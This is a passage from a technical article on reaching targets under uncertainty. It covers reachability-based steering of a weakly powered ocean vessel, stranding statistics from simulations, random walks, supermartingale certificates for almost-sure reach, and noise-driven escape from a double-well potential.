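The vessel problem is small enough to compute easily because the model leaves out inertia. At the ocean data's resolution of one-twelfth of a degree, the whole study region, from Hawaii to Mexico, has about 200,000 cells. Modeling inertia would add two velocity components, which at 100 values each would raise the number of cells to 2 billion.

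Bansal and colleagues survey ways to avoid this growth. Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, which made it possible to compute exact sets for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. For linear systems, a formula gives V at a single point without a grid. Neural networks can also approximate V, but their errors need a separate check.

### Steering by a time-to-reach map

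The value function also provides a controller, since the best heading at any position is the direction in which the function decreases fastest. Wiggert and colleagues explain why the version with a fixed final time T steers badly. If T is too far off, the vessel loiters, because it can make progress later and still arrive in time. If T is too soon for the vessel to arrive, it reduces its distance to the target in the short term, perhaps by leaving a current that would have brought it there later.

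They use a method from Doshi, Bhabra and colleagues (2022), *Hamilton–Jacobi Multi-Time Reachability*, with a different score: the distance from the target at time T, minus the time already spent in the target by then. The model stops the vessel once it arrives, so each hour saved on the way lowers the score by an hour. If J\*(x, t) is the lowest achievable score and it is zero or negative, then

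D\*(x, t) = T + J\*(x, t) − t

is the shortest time in which the vessel can reach the target. For example, suppose the deadline is hour 240, the time is hour 100, and J\* is −60 hours. The vessel can arrive 60 hours before the deadline, at hour 180, so D\* is 80 hours. Where J\* is positive, the target is out of reach by the deadline, and the same controller brings the vessel as close as it can.

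D\* is the *time-to-reach map*. Doering and colleagues account for shallow water by giving an infinite score to any voyage that ends there. The map then excludes the shallows and any water from which the forecast currents would carry the vessel into them whatever it did.

This calculation assumes that the forecast is exact, so it does not include d. The controller instead corrects for forecast errors on two timescales. Once a day, a new forecast arrives and the computer recalculates the map. About every ten minutes, the vessel looks up its actual position on the latest map and heads down the slope at full power. The currents have usually carried it somewhere the forecast did not predict, but the map already contains the fastest route from there. Each lookup therefore amounts to replanning the whole remaining voyage, but requires computing only one gradient.

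This controller is proven to keep the vessel from stranding if the forecasts are perfect and a safe route exists. The proof does not apply to real forecasts, so Doering and colleagues tested the controller in simulation.

### Simulated voyages

The study first let 10,000 vessels drift without power from random places and dates in 2022, counting a vessel as stranded once it entered water less than 150 metres deep. Of these, 1.67 percent stranded within 10 days and 5.04 percent within 90 days. The 90-day figure is a lower bound, because another 18.75 percent left the region in that time and were not counted as stranded.

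The main experiment used 1,146 missions with targets within three degrees of shallow water. Each mission started where a vessel that knew the true currents and ignored the shallows could reach the target in five to nine days. The time limit was 240 hours. The simulated vessel planned with data from the American ocean model HYCOM but moved with currents from a different model, from the European Union's Copernicus service. The root mean square difference between the two was 0.18 m/s, close to the 0.19 m/s error of actual HYCOM forecasts.

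| Controller | Stranded | Arrived within 240 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Map that includes the shallows | 0.96% (11) | 37.26% (427) |
| The same, but steers directly away from shallows within 20 km | 1.31% (15) | 37.17% (426) |
| Map that includes the shallows and a small worst-case error | 1.92% (22) | 33.16% (380) |
| Map without shallows, but steers directly away within 20 km | 2.53% (29) | 36.82% (422) |
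| Map without shallows (the baseline) | 4.71% (54) | 36.91% (423) |
| No motor | 4.89% (56) | 2.53% (29) |

Adding the shallows to the map cut strandings by about four-fifths. By the study's own test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 30 million comparisons. The safer controller also reached the target in four more missions than the baseline, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. The baseline stranded almost as often as a vessel with no motor, so steering toward a target did little by itself to prevent stranding.

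About 62 percent of the missions under the best controller ended with the vessel still at sea. In the earlier study, Wiggert and colleagues reported 82.3 percent arrivals in the Gulf of Mexico for essentially the baseline controller. Doering and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop. First, the new missions were longer and had less time to spare. The longest needed 216 of the 240 hours even with perfect knowledge, whereas the earlier ones needed at most 120 of 150. Second, some missions may have been impossible once the shallows blocked the way. Third, targets near the coast exposed the vessel to tidal currents, which the Copernicus data include and the HYCOM data do not.

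### Preparing for a smaller error than the real one

The third controller in the table plays the game against a weak opponent. Doering and colleagues give the opponent's bound as 0.05 m/s in the conference paper and 0.1 m/s in their earlier preprint, but report identical results in both. They call the bound unrealistically low in each paper.

This controller stranded its vessel twice as often as the one that assumed no error, and arrived less often. The difference of 11 strandings could be due to chance, which would produce one that large about one time in 20 if the runs were independent. The results give no evidence that the added caution helped.

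A possible reason is that the equation depends only on the difference u_max − d_max, so planning for a 0.1 m/s vessel with an error of 0.05 m/s is the same calculation as planning for a 0.05 m/s vessel with a perfect forecast. Such a plan rules out targets and escape routes that the real vessel could often reach. In return, it offers a guarantee against errors up to 0.05 m/s, which is of little use where errors average more than three times that.

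In a similar comparison by Wiggert and colleagues, a controller that allowed for an error of 0.05 m/s succeeded in slightly fewer missions than the same controller without the allowance. The success rates were 96.6 and 97.6 percent with forecasts more accurate than real ones, and 78.6 and 79.1 percent with realistic errors.

### What a success rate supports

Wiggert and colleagues rank three kinds of reliability. The strongest is guaranteed arrival despite any error within a bound, which this vessel cannot have. The second is a proven probability of arrival, which would require a probability distribution for the errors. The leading forecasting services publish a single forecast each day without one, and inventing a distribution would make the result less meaningful. The only kind left is the third, the share of test missions that succeed.

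None of these controllers can guarantee arrival, so a worst-case calculation rates drifting and steering the same, although 37 percent of missions reached the goal with steering and only 2.5 percent with drifting. Simulation also makes it unnecessary to reduce the errors to a simple bound or law, because the differences between two ocean models already have complicated patterns in space and time.

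If the missions were independent, 11 strandings in 1,146 missions would put the true stranding rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But missions in the same week and on the same stretch of coast share currents, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimate applies only to missions drawn in the same way from the same region and year, and only if the two models differ from each other as forecasts differ from the real sea. The arrival rate depends just as much on the choice of missions, as its drop from 82 to 37 percent shows.

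A guarantee can cover rare events that a sample may miss. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per voyage would have about an 11 percent chance of occurring in 1,146 missions. A proof that holds for every error within a bound covers that event if it falls within the bound. The proof also applies to each voyage, whereas a stranding rate of 1 percent is an average over easy and dangerous voyages. That average is enough for the owner of a hundred seaweed farms to plan a budget, but not for someone who must protect one particular reef.

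The evidence for learned controllers on the same problem also comes from tests. *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows* (2025) trained controllers by trial and error in simulated turbulence with the small eddies blurred out, then tested them with the eddies restored. The controllers still navigated successfully, which suggests they can cope with detail missing from their training, but the tests don't establish a limit on how badly a voyage can go.

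### Planning for the mean arrival time

A planner with several forecasts can use all of them. Valyou, Brandman and Lee (2026), in *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles*, give each forecast i a probability pᵢ. For a path γ, let Tᵢ(γ) be the time the vehicle needs to follow it if forecast i is right. They look for the path with the smallest mean,

p₁T₁(γ) + p₂T₂(γ) + … + pₙTₙ(γ).

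Calculating travel time from the average current gives a different answer from averaging the travel times. If a vehicle with a speed of 1 m/s is equally likely to meet a 0.2 m/s current from ahead or from behind, the average current is zero. The mean travel time is about 4 percent longer than in still water, because a current from ahead adds more time than a current from behind saves.

In examples where two forecasts imply similar travel times, the path with the best mean travel time runs roughly between the paths that are best for each forecast alone. In another example, the two forecasts contain whirlpools that move in opposite directions, and the best mean-time path resembles neither single-forecast path. With five varied forecasts, it departs most from the single-forecast paths where the travel times disagree most.

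The method does not extend to the drifting vessel as it stands. To stay on a chosen path, a vehicle must cancel the part of the current that runs across it. With top speed s, a current a along the path and a current b across it, the speed over the ground is

a + √(s² − b²).

A 1 m/s vehicle in a cross-current of 0.6 m/s still makes 0.8 m/s along its path. A 0.1 m/s vessel in a cross-current of 0.5 m/s cannot hold its path, because it is too slow to cancel the sideways drift. Valyou and colleagues therefore assume that every current is slower than the vehicle, which makes every point reachable, and they list dropping this assumption as future work. That would take more than a new speed formula, because a plan's mean arrival time is infinite if even one forecast with positive probability makes the vessel miss the target permanently. If every available plan carries such a risk, all their means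 are infinite and cannot be used to rank them.

Valyou and colleagues also call it a significant limitation that their method does not address the worst case, since the path with the best mean may be very slow under one of the forecasts. The plan also does not use anything the vehicle learns on the way, because the path is the same whichever forecast turns out to be right. The ten-minute corrections of Doering and colleagues respond to the vessel's actual drift, but their controller relies on a single forecast. One could combine the two methods by using an ensemble of forecasts to choose each new heading.

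Suitable ensembles exist, at least for research. Lermusiaux (2024) describes an ocean experiment from February to April 2024 that used large ensembles to forecast the reachable sets and best paths of underwater gliders. For a fixed path, such an ensemble also gives a deadline probability, the total probability of the forecasts under which the vehicle arrives in time. The accuracy of this probability depends on the ensemble, because the true current may match none of its members.

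## A random walk with a weak push toward home

The drifting vessel's forecast errors had no probability law. With such a law, an engineer can sometimes guarantee arrival with probability one and bound the average time, even when the control is weaker than the disturbance. The standard example is a *random walk* on a line. A point starts 10 units from home and moves one unit per step, toward home with probability p and away from it otherwise, independently of earlier steps. Its average movement toward home is 2p − 1 units per step. At p = 0.6, this push is 0.2 units, and the random part of each step is about five times as large.

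For any p below one, the walk could step away from home every time, so the worst-case hitting time is infinite.

### Three values of p

The point has to pass through every position on the way, so the journey from 10 consists of ten one-unit journeys with the same statistics. Let m be the mean time for one of them. The first step takes one unit of time. With probability 1 − p it goes the wrong way, and the point then has two units to make up:

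m = 1 + (1 − p) · 2m.

At p = 0.6 the solution is m = 5, so the mean time to reach home from 10 is 50 steps. At p = 0.5 the equation becomes m = 1 + m, which has no finite solution, so the mean is infinite. At p = 0.4 the only finite solution is −5, but a time cannot be negative, so the mean is also infinite.

If each one-unit step is toward home with probability p and away otherwise, the probability h that the point ever gets one unit closer to home satisfies h = p + (1 − p)h², whose solutions are 1 and p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 both equal 1, so the point gets home with probability 1. At p = 0.4 the point drifts outward on average and may never return, so h is the smaller solution, 2/3. From 10 units away, the probability of ever getting home is then (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent.

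| Probability of a step toward home | Ever arrives | Mean hitting time | Still out after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | With probability one | 50 steps | Practically none |
| 0.5 | With probability one | Infinite | About 0.8% |
| 0.4 | With probability 1.7% | Infinite | About 98.3% |

Half of the fair walks (p = 0.5) reach home within about 220 steps. The fraction that has not reached home after n steps is close to 8/√n for large n, so waiting a hundred times longer reduces it only tenfold. A deadline that 99 percent of walks meet would have to be about 640,000 steps.

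At p = 0.4, the few runs that reach home take 50 steps on average, the same as at p = 0.6. Each step toward home multiplies the chance of eventually arriving by 3/2, so among runs that arrive, the probability of a homeward step is 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6. Timing only completed trips therefore cannot distinguish the two walks.

When p is close to 0.5, the guarantee depends on very small differences in p. At p = 0.501 the walk takes 5,000 steps on average to reach home, while at p = 0.499 about 4 percent of runs never arrive. An engineer would have to record roughly a million steps to tell these two values apart.

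The same walk describes a queue at a server, one of the examples in *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the times between arrivals and the service times are exponentially distributed, with means of three minutes and two minutes. While there is work to do, the next event is a completed job with probability 0.6 and a new arrival with probability 0.4. A backlog of ten jobs therefore clears after 50 events on average, which takes an hour. If jobs arrived as fast as the server could handle them, the backlog would still clear with probability one, but the mean time to clear it would be infinite.

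### Ranking supermartingales

The equations for m and h rely on unit steps and a constant p. A *certificate* works for many more systems. It is a function on states whose one-step inequalities prove a claim about whole runs without calculating the runs.

**Theorem.** Let V be a non-negative function of the state and let ε > 0. Suppose that from every state x outside the target, the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x) − ε. Then the system reaches the target with probability one, and the expected hitting time from a starting state x is at most V(x)/ε.

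The proof only needs addition:

1. Freeze each run when it enters the target, and let Vₖ be the value of V at step k. Frozen runs don't change, and on the others V falls by at least ε on average, so E[Vₖ₊₁] ≤ E[Vₖ] − ε · P(τ > k).
2. Adding these inequalities for the first n steps gives E[Vₙ] ≤ V(x) − ε · [P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + … + P(τ > n − 1)].
3. Since Vₙ cannot be negative, the sum in brackets is at most V(x)/ε for every n. As n grows, that sum approaches E[τ], which is therefore at most V(x)/ε. A finite mean also implies arrival with probability one. ∎

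At p = 0.6, taking V as the distance from home gives ε = 0.2 and a bound of 10/0.2 = 50 steps, which equals the exact mean arrival time. Other choices of V can give much looser bounds. One example is the system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), with w uniform between −1 and 1 and the target |x| < 2. From x = 10, V = |x| gives a bound of 50 steps on the mean arrival time, and V = x² gives 235. Without noise, the system would reach the target in 16 steps.

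The theorem also applies when an opponent influences the odds, as long as the inequality holds for every choice the opponent can make. If the opponent can set p anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65 before each step, then ε is 0.1 and the walk takes at most 100 steps on average to reach home from 10.

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. A V that satisfies the theorem is a *ranking supermartingale*, a name that Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced in 2013 for proofs that randomised programs halt. Proving such results with a function that falls on average is an older idea, which Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, trace to F. G. Foster. His drift criterion from the early 1950s established when a random process with infinitely many states keeps returning.

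In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues apply the theorem to neural controllers and train a second network to serve as V. They point out that the usual stochastic Lyapunov functions, which need only fall on average, with no fixed minimum decrease, don't bound the time to reach the goal.

### An exponential bound on late arrivals

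With the mean at most V(x)/ε, Markov's inequality gives P(τ ≥ t) ≤ V(x)/(εt). If V never changes by more than c in one step, Lechner and colleagues' proof gives a bound that falls exponentially:

P(τ ≥ t) ≤ exp(εV(x)/(c + ε)²) · exp(−tε²/(2(c + ε)²)).

The derivation adds ε back to V for every step taken. The resulting quantity, Vₖ + εk, is still a supermartingale until the run reaches the goal, and it changes by at most c + ε per step. If the run has not reached the goal by step t, this quantity has risen from V(x) to at least εt. By Azuma's inequality, a supermartingale with steps no larger than s rises by a or more within t steps with probability at most exp(−a²/(2ts²)). Setting a = εt − V(x) and s = c + ε, then simplifying, gives the bound.

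For the walk with p = 0.6, c is 1. The probability that the walk has not reached home by step 500 is at most 10 percent by Markov's inequality and at most 0.4 percent by the exponential bound. The true value is about 4 in a million. The exponential bound is useless for short deadlines because it exceeds one until step 100, and it is tighter than Markov's only from about step 200. In Lechner and colleagues' statement of the theorem, c limits the distance between successive states, but their proof works only if c limits the change in V. When V is steep, c has to be the larger of the two limits.

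### Why the fair walk needs two functions

The fair walk has no ranking supermartingale, because one would imply that the mean time to reach the goal is finite, and it is infinite. The game in which each gamble may quadruple the remaining work has none either, because a ranking supermartingale would bound the expected time from x by V(x)/ε against every opponent, and no single number does.

A proof rule is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true claim of the kind it addresses. The ranking rule is sound but incomplete for proving that a system reaches its goal with probability one.

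Setting ε to zero would admit the fair walk, but the rule would no longer be sound. A constant V never rises, and that is just as true of a point that never moves. The remedy is to use two functions. A *drift function* V shows that the state doesn't escape to infinity, and a *variant* U shows that it always has some chance of progress. A slightly simplified form of Labbadi and colleagues' rule has four conditions, which must hold at every state outside the target that a run can visit:

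- V is non-negative, and its expected next value is at most its present value.
- Every state with U ≤ 0 lies in the target.
- Wherever V is at most r, U is at most some number H(r).
- Wherever U is at most r, it falls by at least δ(r) in the next step with probability at least ε(r). Both numbers are positive.

Arrival with probability one follows in three steps.

1. *V probably stays low.* The probability that V ever reaches a level r before arrival is at most V(x)/r. To see this, stop each run when it reaches r. The average of V is then still at most V(x), but it is also at least r times the probability of having reached r.
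2. *While V stays below r, the system keeps getting a chance to arrive.* U is then at most h = H(r), so M successive falls are enough to bring it to zero, where M is h/δ(h) rounded up. The probability of M such falls in a row is at least ε(h)ᴹ. The system gets a new chance of at least this size every M steps, so the probability that it misses all of them is zero.
3. *Only runs on which V reaches r can fail to arrive.* The probability of never arriving is therefore at most V(x)/r. This holds for every r, however large, so the probability is zero. ∎

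For the fair walk, both functions can be the distance from home. Each step leaves the expected distance unchanged and reduces the actual distance by 1 with probability 1/2. Starting 10 units from home, the walk has at most a 1 percent chance of reaching 1,000 units before it gets home. From any distance below 1,000, a run of homeward steps long enough to reach home is very unlikely, but it has a positive probability that doesn't shrink with time.

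The walk with p = 0.4 also has a variant, since each step moves toward home with probability 0.4, but it has no drift function, and most runs escape. Runs can escape even when the average movement is zero. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani, 2025) gives the example x(k+1) = x(k) + x(k)²w(k), with w uniform between −1 and 1. The noise grows with the square of the distance, so one large step makes a larger one likely. From any start beyond 4, the distance more than doubles at every step, forever, with probability at least 13 percent.

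### An error in an earlier version

The fourth condition lets δ and ε depend on the level of U. A version published in 2024 let them depend on the level of V instead, and Labbadi and colleagues show that this makes the rule unsound. In step 2 of the proof, U is still below h after it falls, so the same δ and ε apply to the next fall. Under the 2024 version, the next fall could be smaller or less likely, because V may have risen.

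For some systems, no constant ε works. In one of Labbadi and colleagues' examples, a point at distance x attempts a random step with probability 1/2ˣ (with x rounded up) each turn and otherwise stays where it is. At distance 20, it waits about a million turns on average between attempts. It still gets home with probability one, and the rule can be used to prove this with an ε(r) that halves with each extra unit of distance.

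### How to build a drift function for any walk that arrives

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved completeness for programs that make discrete random choices while an opponent makes others, which settled a question that had been open for 40 years. The central step constructs V from the probabilities of straying far away. On the fair walk, the probability of getting out to distance N before home, starting from x, is x/N, or 1 if x is already beyond N. Take the distances Nₖ = k · 2ᵏ, which are 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, and add up the probabilities:

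V(x) = min(1, x/2) + min(1, x/8) + min(1, x/24) + min(1, x/64) + …

No term rises on average, because each is the probability of a future event. The sum is finite for every x because the distances grow so fast. The sum also grows without limit as x does, because more and more terms reach 1. The general proof numbers the program's states and uses the probability of reaching a state with a high number, which tends to zero as that number grows whenever the program halts with probability one.

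Labbadi and colleagues extended completeness to continuous states and to systems that jump, where nearby states can behave very differently. *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026) develops a continuous-time version of the pair. Completeness only means that suitable functions exist. No algorithm can find a certificate whenever one exists, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

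### What polynomials cannot certify

In practice, engineers choose a *template*, such as all quadratic functions, and let a computer look for suitable coefficients. Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems*, show that this can fail on very simple systems. Their first linear example is a fair walk with steps of varying size,

x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k),

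where w is uniform between −1 and 1 and the target is |x| < 2. They use V = |x| and U = |x| − 1.

- *Drift.* Outside the target, a step of at most 1 cannot carry the point across zero. The inward and outward steps balance, and the expected next value of |x| is exactly |x|.
- *Variant.* U is zero or negative only where |x| ≤ 1, which is inside the target. Wherever V ≤ r, U is at most r − 1. For any δ between 0 and 1, U falls by at least δ when w points inward with size δ or more, which has probability (1 − δ)/2. With δ = 1/2, that is one step in four.

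Kordabad and colleagues rely on the flawed 2024 rule, but correcting it changes nothing here because δ and ε are constants. They also write the drift condition as a strict decrease, which |x| does not satisfy, but the proof only requires that V not increase.

Now try V = ax² + bx + c. It has to grow in both directions, so a is positive. Since w has mean zero and mean square 1/3, the expected change in one step is

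a · E[w²] + (2ax + b) · E[w] = a/3.

This is positive everywhere, so every quadratic rises on average at every state. Higher-degree polynomials don't work either. Any polynomial that grows in both directions curves upward far from zero, so an outward step there adds more than an equal inward step removes. |x| works because it is straight on each side of zero.

For some systems, polynomials fail for a different reason. Kordabad and colleagues' other example has two positive coordinates:

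ξ(k+1) = ½ξ(k)(1 + η(k) + w(k)), η(k+1) = ½η(k).

A large η makes ξ grow, but η halves at every step, so ξ eventually shrinks too. From ξ = η = 1,024, η falls to 1 after ten steps, and by then ξ is at least 2⁵⁵, about 36 quadrillion. As the starting values increase, the growth in ξ exceeds any fixed power of its starting value. A polynomial V would therefore have to rise along the way, but ln(1 + ξ) + η² does not, because the logarithm compresses the growth in ξ.

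Polynomials are still popular because a computer can search them efficiently. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is non-negative, and standard solvers can look for coefficients that give it this form. Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani use this method to search for both V and U. To handle the variant's probability, they require U to fall for every disturbance in a small ball and let the solver adjust the ball's radius. A successful search proves arrival, but a failed one is inconclusive because a certificate may exist outside the template.

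### Which linear systems arrive

For linear systems with random noise, an engineer can often answer the question from the matrices alone. The model is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k),

where w has mean zero and can take any value near zero. The *eigenvalues* of A describe how much it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions, and the *spectral radius* is the largest of their absolute values. Kordabad and colleagues ask whether the state reaches a bounded open target around the origin with probability one from every start.

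| Spectral radius | Further conditions | Arrives with probability one | Drift function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | Yes | Quadratic |
| Exactly 1 | One or two eigenvalues of size 1, no growing block, noise in every direction | Yes | √(ln‖x‖) |
| Exactly 1 | Three or more eigenvalues of size 1, no growing block, noise in every direction | No | None |
| Exactly 1 | A growing block | No | None |
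| Above 1 | None | No | None |

When the spectral radius is below 1, the state reaches the target under random noise, however small the target is, because the noise eventually produces a run of disturbances small enough for the state to settle there. An opponent on the controlled line, by contrast, could keep the point out of |x| ≤ 0.5 forever with pushes of 0.6. When the spectral radius is above 1, the state escapes under random noise with positive probability from some distant starting points.

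At exactly 1, the answer depends on n, the number of directions in which nothing pulls the state back. After k steps, the noise has spread the state over a width of about √k in each of these directions, so the probability of being near the origin is proportional to 1/k^(n/2). Adding these probabilities over all k gives the mean number of visits, which is infinite for n = 1 and n = 2 but finite for n = 3. When n = 3, the state therefore visits the target only finitely often, and it may never reach the target if it starts far away. This extends the classical result that random walks return on a line and in a plane but may never return in three dimensions.

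The drift function also has to change with the dimension. In the plane, a sideways step always increases the distance from the origin, so ‖x‖ rises on average and no longer works. The logarithm of the distance has an average change near zero, and taking its square root adds just enough concavity to make the result fall on average far from the origin. In three dimensions, the functions whose average change is zero level off instead of growing, so they cannot rule out escape. Kordabad and colleagues' proof for the plane contains an inequality that holds only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, in coordinates where A acts as a rotation. For an ordinary walk, where A is the identity, rescaling the coordinates fixes this. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give a separate explicit proof for the walk on a two-dimensional grid, which earlier methods of this kind could not handle.

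A *growing block*, or Jordan block larger than 1×1, occurs when the state in one direction keeps adding to the state in another. For example, a coasting spacecraft may receive small random kicks to its velocity, which in turn changes its position. After k steps, its velocity spreads to about √k and its position to about k^(3/2), so the probability that both are small is proportional to 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum over all k, even though there are only two dimensions. The craft may pass its home position many times, but it tends to pass faster each time, so it may never reach a target that also limits velocity.

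Noise that acts in too few directions can also keep the system from reaching its goal. If A is the identity in the plane and each disturbance adds the same amount to both coordinates, the difference between the coordinates never changes. If that difference starts at 100, the point never gets closer to the origin than about 71 units.

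## A state trapped behind an energy barrier

A closed-loop system can also miss its target by settling in the wrong place. Suppose a policy drives a cart along a track at velocity 4x − 4x³, where x is the cart's position, and the target is a small interval around x = +1. The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and +1. The cart settles at +1 if it starts at a positive position, but if it starts at a negative position, it settles at −1 and the policy holds it there.

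With random noise, the model is

dx = −U′(x) dt + σ dW, with U(x) = (x² − 1)².

W is *Brownian motion*, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Its change over a time h is independent of the past and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance h. The *potential* U has two valleys, at −1 and +1, separated by a hill of height 1 at x = 0. The state drifts downhill while the noise perturbs it. From −1, the state reaches +1 with probability one for every σ above zero, but the average time this takes depends very strongly on σ.

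### How long the crossing takes

The Eyring-Kramers formula, which Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews, approximates the mean crossing time as

E[τ] ≈ 2π / √(U″(−1) · |U″(0)|) · exp(2[U(0) − U(−1)]/σ²).

For this potential, U″ is 8 at the valley and −4 at the hilltop, so the mean is about 1.11 · exp(2/σ²). The height of the hill appears in the exponent, while the curvatures affect only the factor in front.

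| σ² | Mean crossing time by the formula | Chance of crossing within 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 165 | Above 99% |
| 0.2 | 24,500 | About 4% |
| 0.1 | 539 million | About 1 in 540,000 |

Going from the first row to the last halves σ and multiplies the mean time by more than three million.

The formula is approximate, and its relative error vanishes only as the noise becomes weak. In one dimension, an exact integral gives about 182 at σ² = 0.4, a tenth more than the formula. According to Berglund, the formula was not fully proved for several dimensions until 2004. That proof covers systems without inertia. The formula for a state with both position and velocity remained an open problem until Lee, Ramil and Seo derived it in *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025).

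The last column of the table uses the distribution of the crossing time. The state spends nearly all its time near −1 and occasionally starts to climb the barrier. Each attempt has a tiny chance of success and is nearly independent of earlier ones, so for weak noise the crossing time is close to exponentially distributed. The chance of waiting longer than s times the mean is then about e⁻ˢ. At σ² = 0.1, about 99.8 percent of simulations lasting a million time units would show no crossing, even though the state almost surely crosses eventually.

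### A bounded disturbance

Now replace the noise by a disturbance d that never exceeds a bound D:

dx/dt = −U′(x) + d, with |d| ≤ D.

The hill is steepest at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58), where its slope is 8/(3√3), about 1.54. If D is below this slope, a state starting at −1 cannot get past that point, even if the disturbance always pushes toward the target. The state therefore reaches the target with probability zero under every probability law that respects the bound.

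*From Flows to Maps* (Yu and Wang, 2026) studies such thresholds as the "intensity of attraction", the largest disturbance bound that a resting state can withstand without leaving its valley. Its example, dx/dt = x − x³, has a threshold of 2/(3√3). The cart's equation describes the same system running four times as fast, so its threshold is four times as high.

When the disturbance bound is above the threshold, a crossing is possible but may still be extremely unlikely. Yu and Wang simulated their example with a separate random kick every 0.1 time units. With the bound 20 percent above the threshold, a constant push toward the barrier took the state across in 66 steps. With kicks drawn uniformly from the allowed range, the probability of crossing within 2,000 steps was below 10⁻¹². When the distribution favored harmful kicks, the probability was 99.9 percent with the bound only 10 percent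 above the threshold.

Crossing was also more likely with longer kicks. With the weighted law and the bound 5 percent above the threshold, the probability of crossing by time 200 was 61 percent for kicks lasting 0.2 time units, 8 percent for 0.1 and 0.08 percent for 0.05. Independent kicks average out more when they are shorter, while a steady push does not average out. *Escape from attracting sets in randomly perturbed systems* (2010) also finds a minimum amplitude for escape under bounded noise, and derives a power law for the mean escape time just above it.

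### How much control gives a deadline

An opponent can keep the cart at −1 by doing nothing, so a guarantee against an opponent requires more control. Suppose the controller can add a push of up to c to the existing policy. Pushing right at full strength, it moves the cart at a speed of at least c − D − U′(x). This is positive all the way from −1 to +1 exactly when

c − D > 8/(3√3) ≈ 1.54.

On the line, any positive control margin c − D was enough, but here the margin has to exceed the steepest slope of the hill. For an opponent with D = 0.5, the added push c has to exceed about 2.04. The worst-case crossing time is then the integral of 1/(c − D − U′(x)) from −1 to +1.

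| Added push c | Worst-case time from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|
| 2.04 or less | No guarantee |
| 2.05 | 11.6 |
| 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.8 |

Close to the threshold, the time grows as the inverse square root of the excess push, far slower than the exponential growth under weak noise. The controller needs the extra push only until the cart passes x = 0.13. After that, the original policy is stronger than this opponent and carries the cart into any interval around +1 with a half-width above about 0.07, where it stays.

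### The tail of the noise

The cart eventually reaches its goal with probability one under Gaussian noise, and with probability zero under a disturbance that is always weaker than 1.54. Data may not show which model is right. If an engineer logs the average push over each time unit, Gaussian noise with σ² = 0.1 gives these averages a standard deviation of 0.32, and a log of 10,000 of them has only about a 1 percent chance of containing one stronger than 1.54. Under both models, the cart will almost certainly still be at −1 at any practical deadline.

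Noise with occasional large jumps also changes the answer for practical deadlines. *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel, 2007) compares how long a state stays within one unit of its resting point when the noise is multiplied by a small intensity s and s shrinks.

| Noise | Mean exit time for small s |
|---|---|
| Jumps larger than u arrive at a rate of u⁻ʳ in each direction | About 1/(2sʳ) |
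| Jump rate exp(−u^α), with α below 1 | Its logarithm grows like 1/s^α |
| Jump rate exp(−u^α), with α above 1 | Its logarithm grows like (1/s) · \|ln s\|^(1−1/α) |
| Gaussian noise without jumps | Its logarithm grows like 2H/s², where H is the barrier height |

With r = 2 and s = 0.1, the first row gives a mean escape time of about 50 time units. With Gaussian noise of the same intensity and a barrier of height 1, the escape time is of the order of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. A large jump can take the state past the barrier all at once, so the leading term in the first row depends on the distance to the edge, not the barrier's height. Even very light-tailed jumps, with α above 2, do not reproduce the Gaussian result.

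This difference matters in climate science. Imkeller and colleagues report that Ditlevsen found heavy-tailed noise in a record from a Greenland ice core. In a model with this noise, large jumps cause the abrupt climate changes of the last ice age.

A fitted standard deviation is not enough to support a claim about a controlled system crossing a barrier. The claim also depends on how often the disturbance is much larger than anything in the data, and on how long it lasts.

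### When a simulation breaks the guarantee

To simulate the double well, a computer has to advance it in time steps. The simplest method, called Euler-Maruyama, computes the velocity at the current state, holds it for a time Δt and adds the noise:

x(n+1) = x(n) + 4x(n)(1 − x(n)²)Δt + σ√Δt · w(n),

where the w(n) are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani show in *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* that this step can destroy almost-sure reach. Whenever |x| is at least √(1 + 3/(4Δt)), the noise-free part of the step flips the sign of x and at least doubles its size.

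With Δt = 0.01, that limit is about 8.7. From x = 10, the noise-free steps go to −29.6, then to about 1,007, then to about −41 million. In the continuous system, the inward pull brings the state from 10 to below 2 in about 0.03 time units. The simulated state overshoots because the method holds the initial velocity for too long.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so from any start it can push the simulated state past the limit, after which the state has a positive probability of doubling forever. The discretised system therefore reaches +1 with probability below one from every start outside the target. For starts near −1 the difference is negligible in practice, because even with a coarse step of 0.1, it takes a disturbance of about seven standard deviations to push the state past the limit. But almost-sure reach requires a probability of exactly one, so no certificate of it exists for the discretised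 model.

*Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* showed in 2009 that Euler's method can fail to converge when the coefficients of an equation grow faster than linearly. "Tamed" methods limit how far the drift can move the state in one step. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Geometric Ergodicity and Strong Error Estimates for Tamed Schemes of Super-linear SODEs*, construct a family of tamed methods that preserves the long-run behaviour of the original equation. However, taming generally makes a polynomial system non-polynomial, which rules out the sum-of-squares search for certificates.

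### A certificate without time steps

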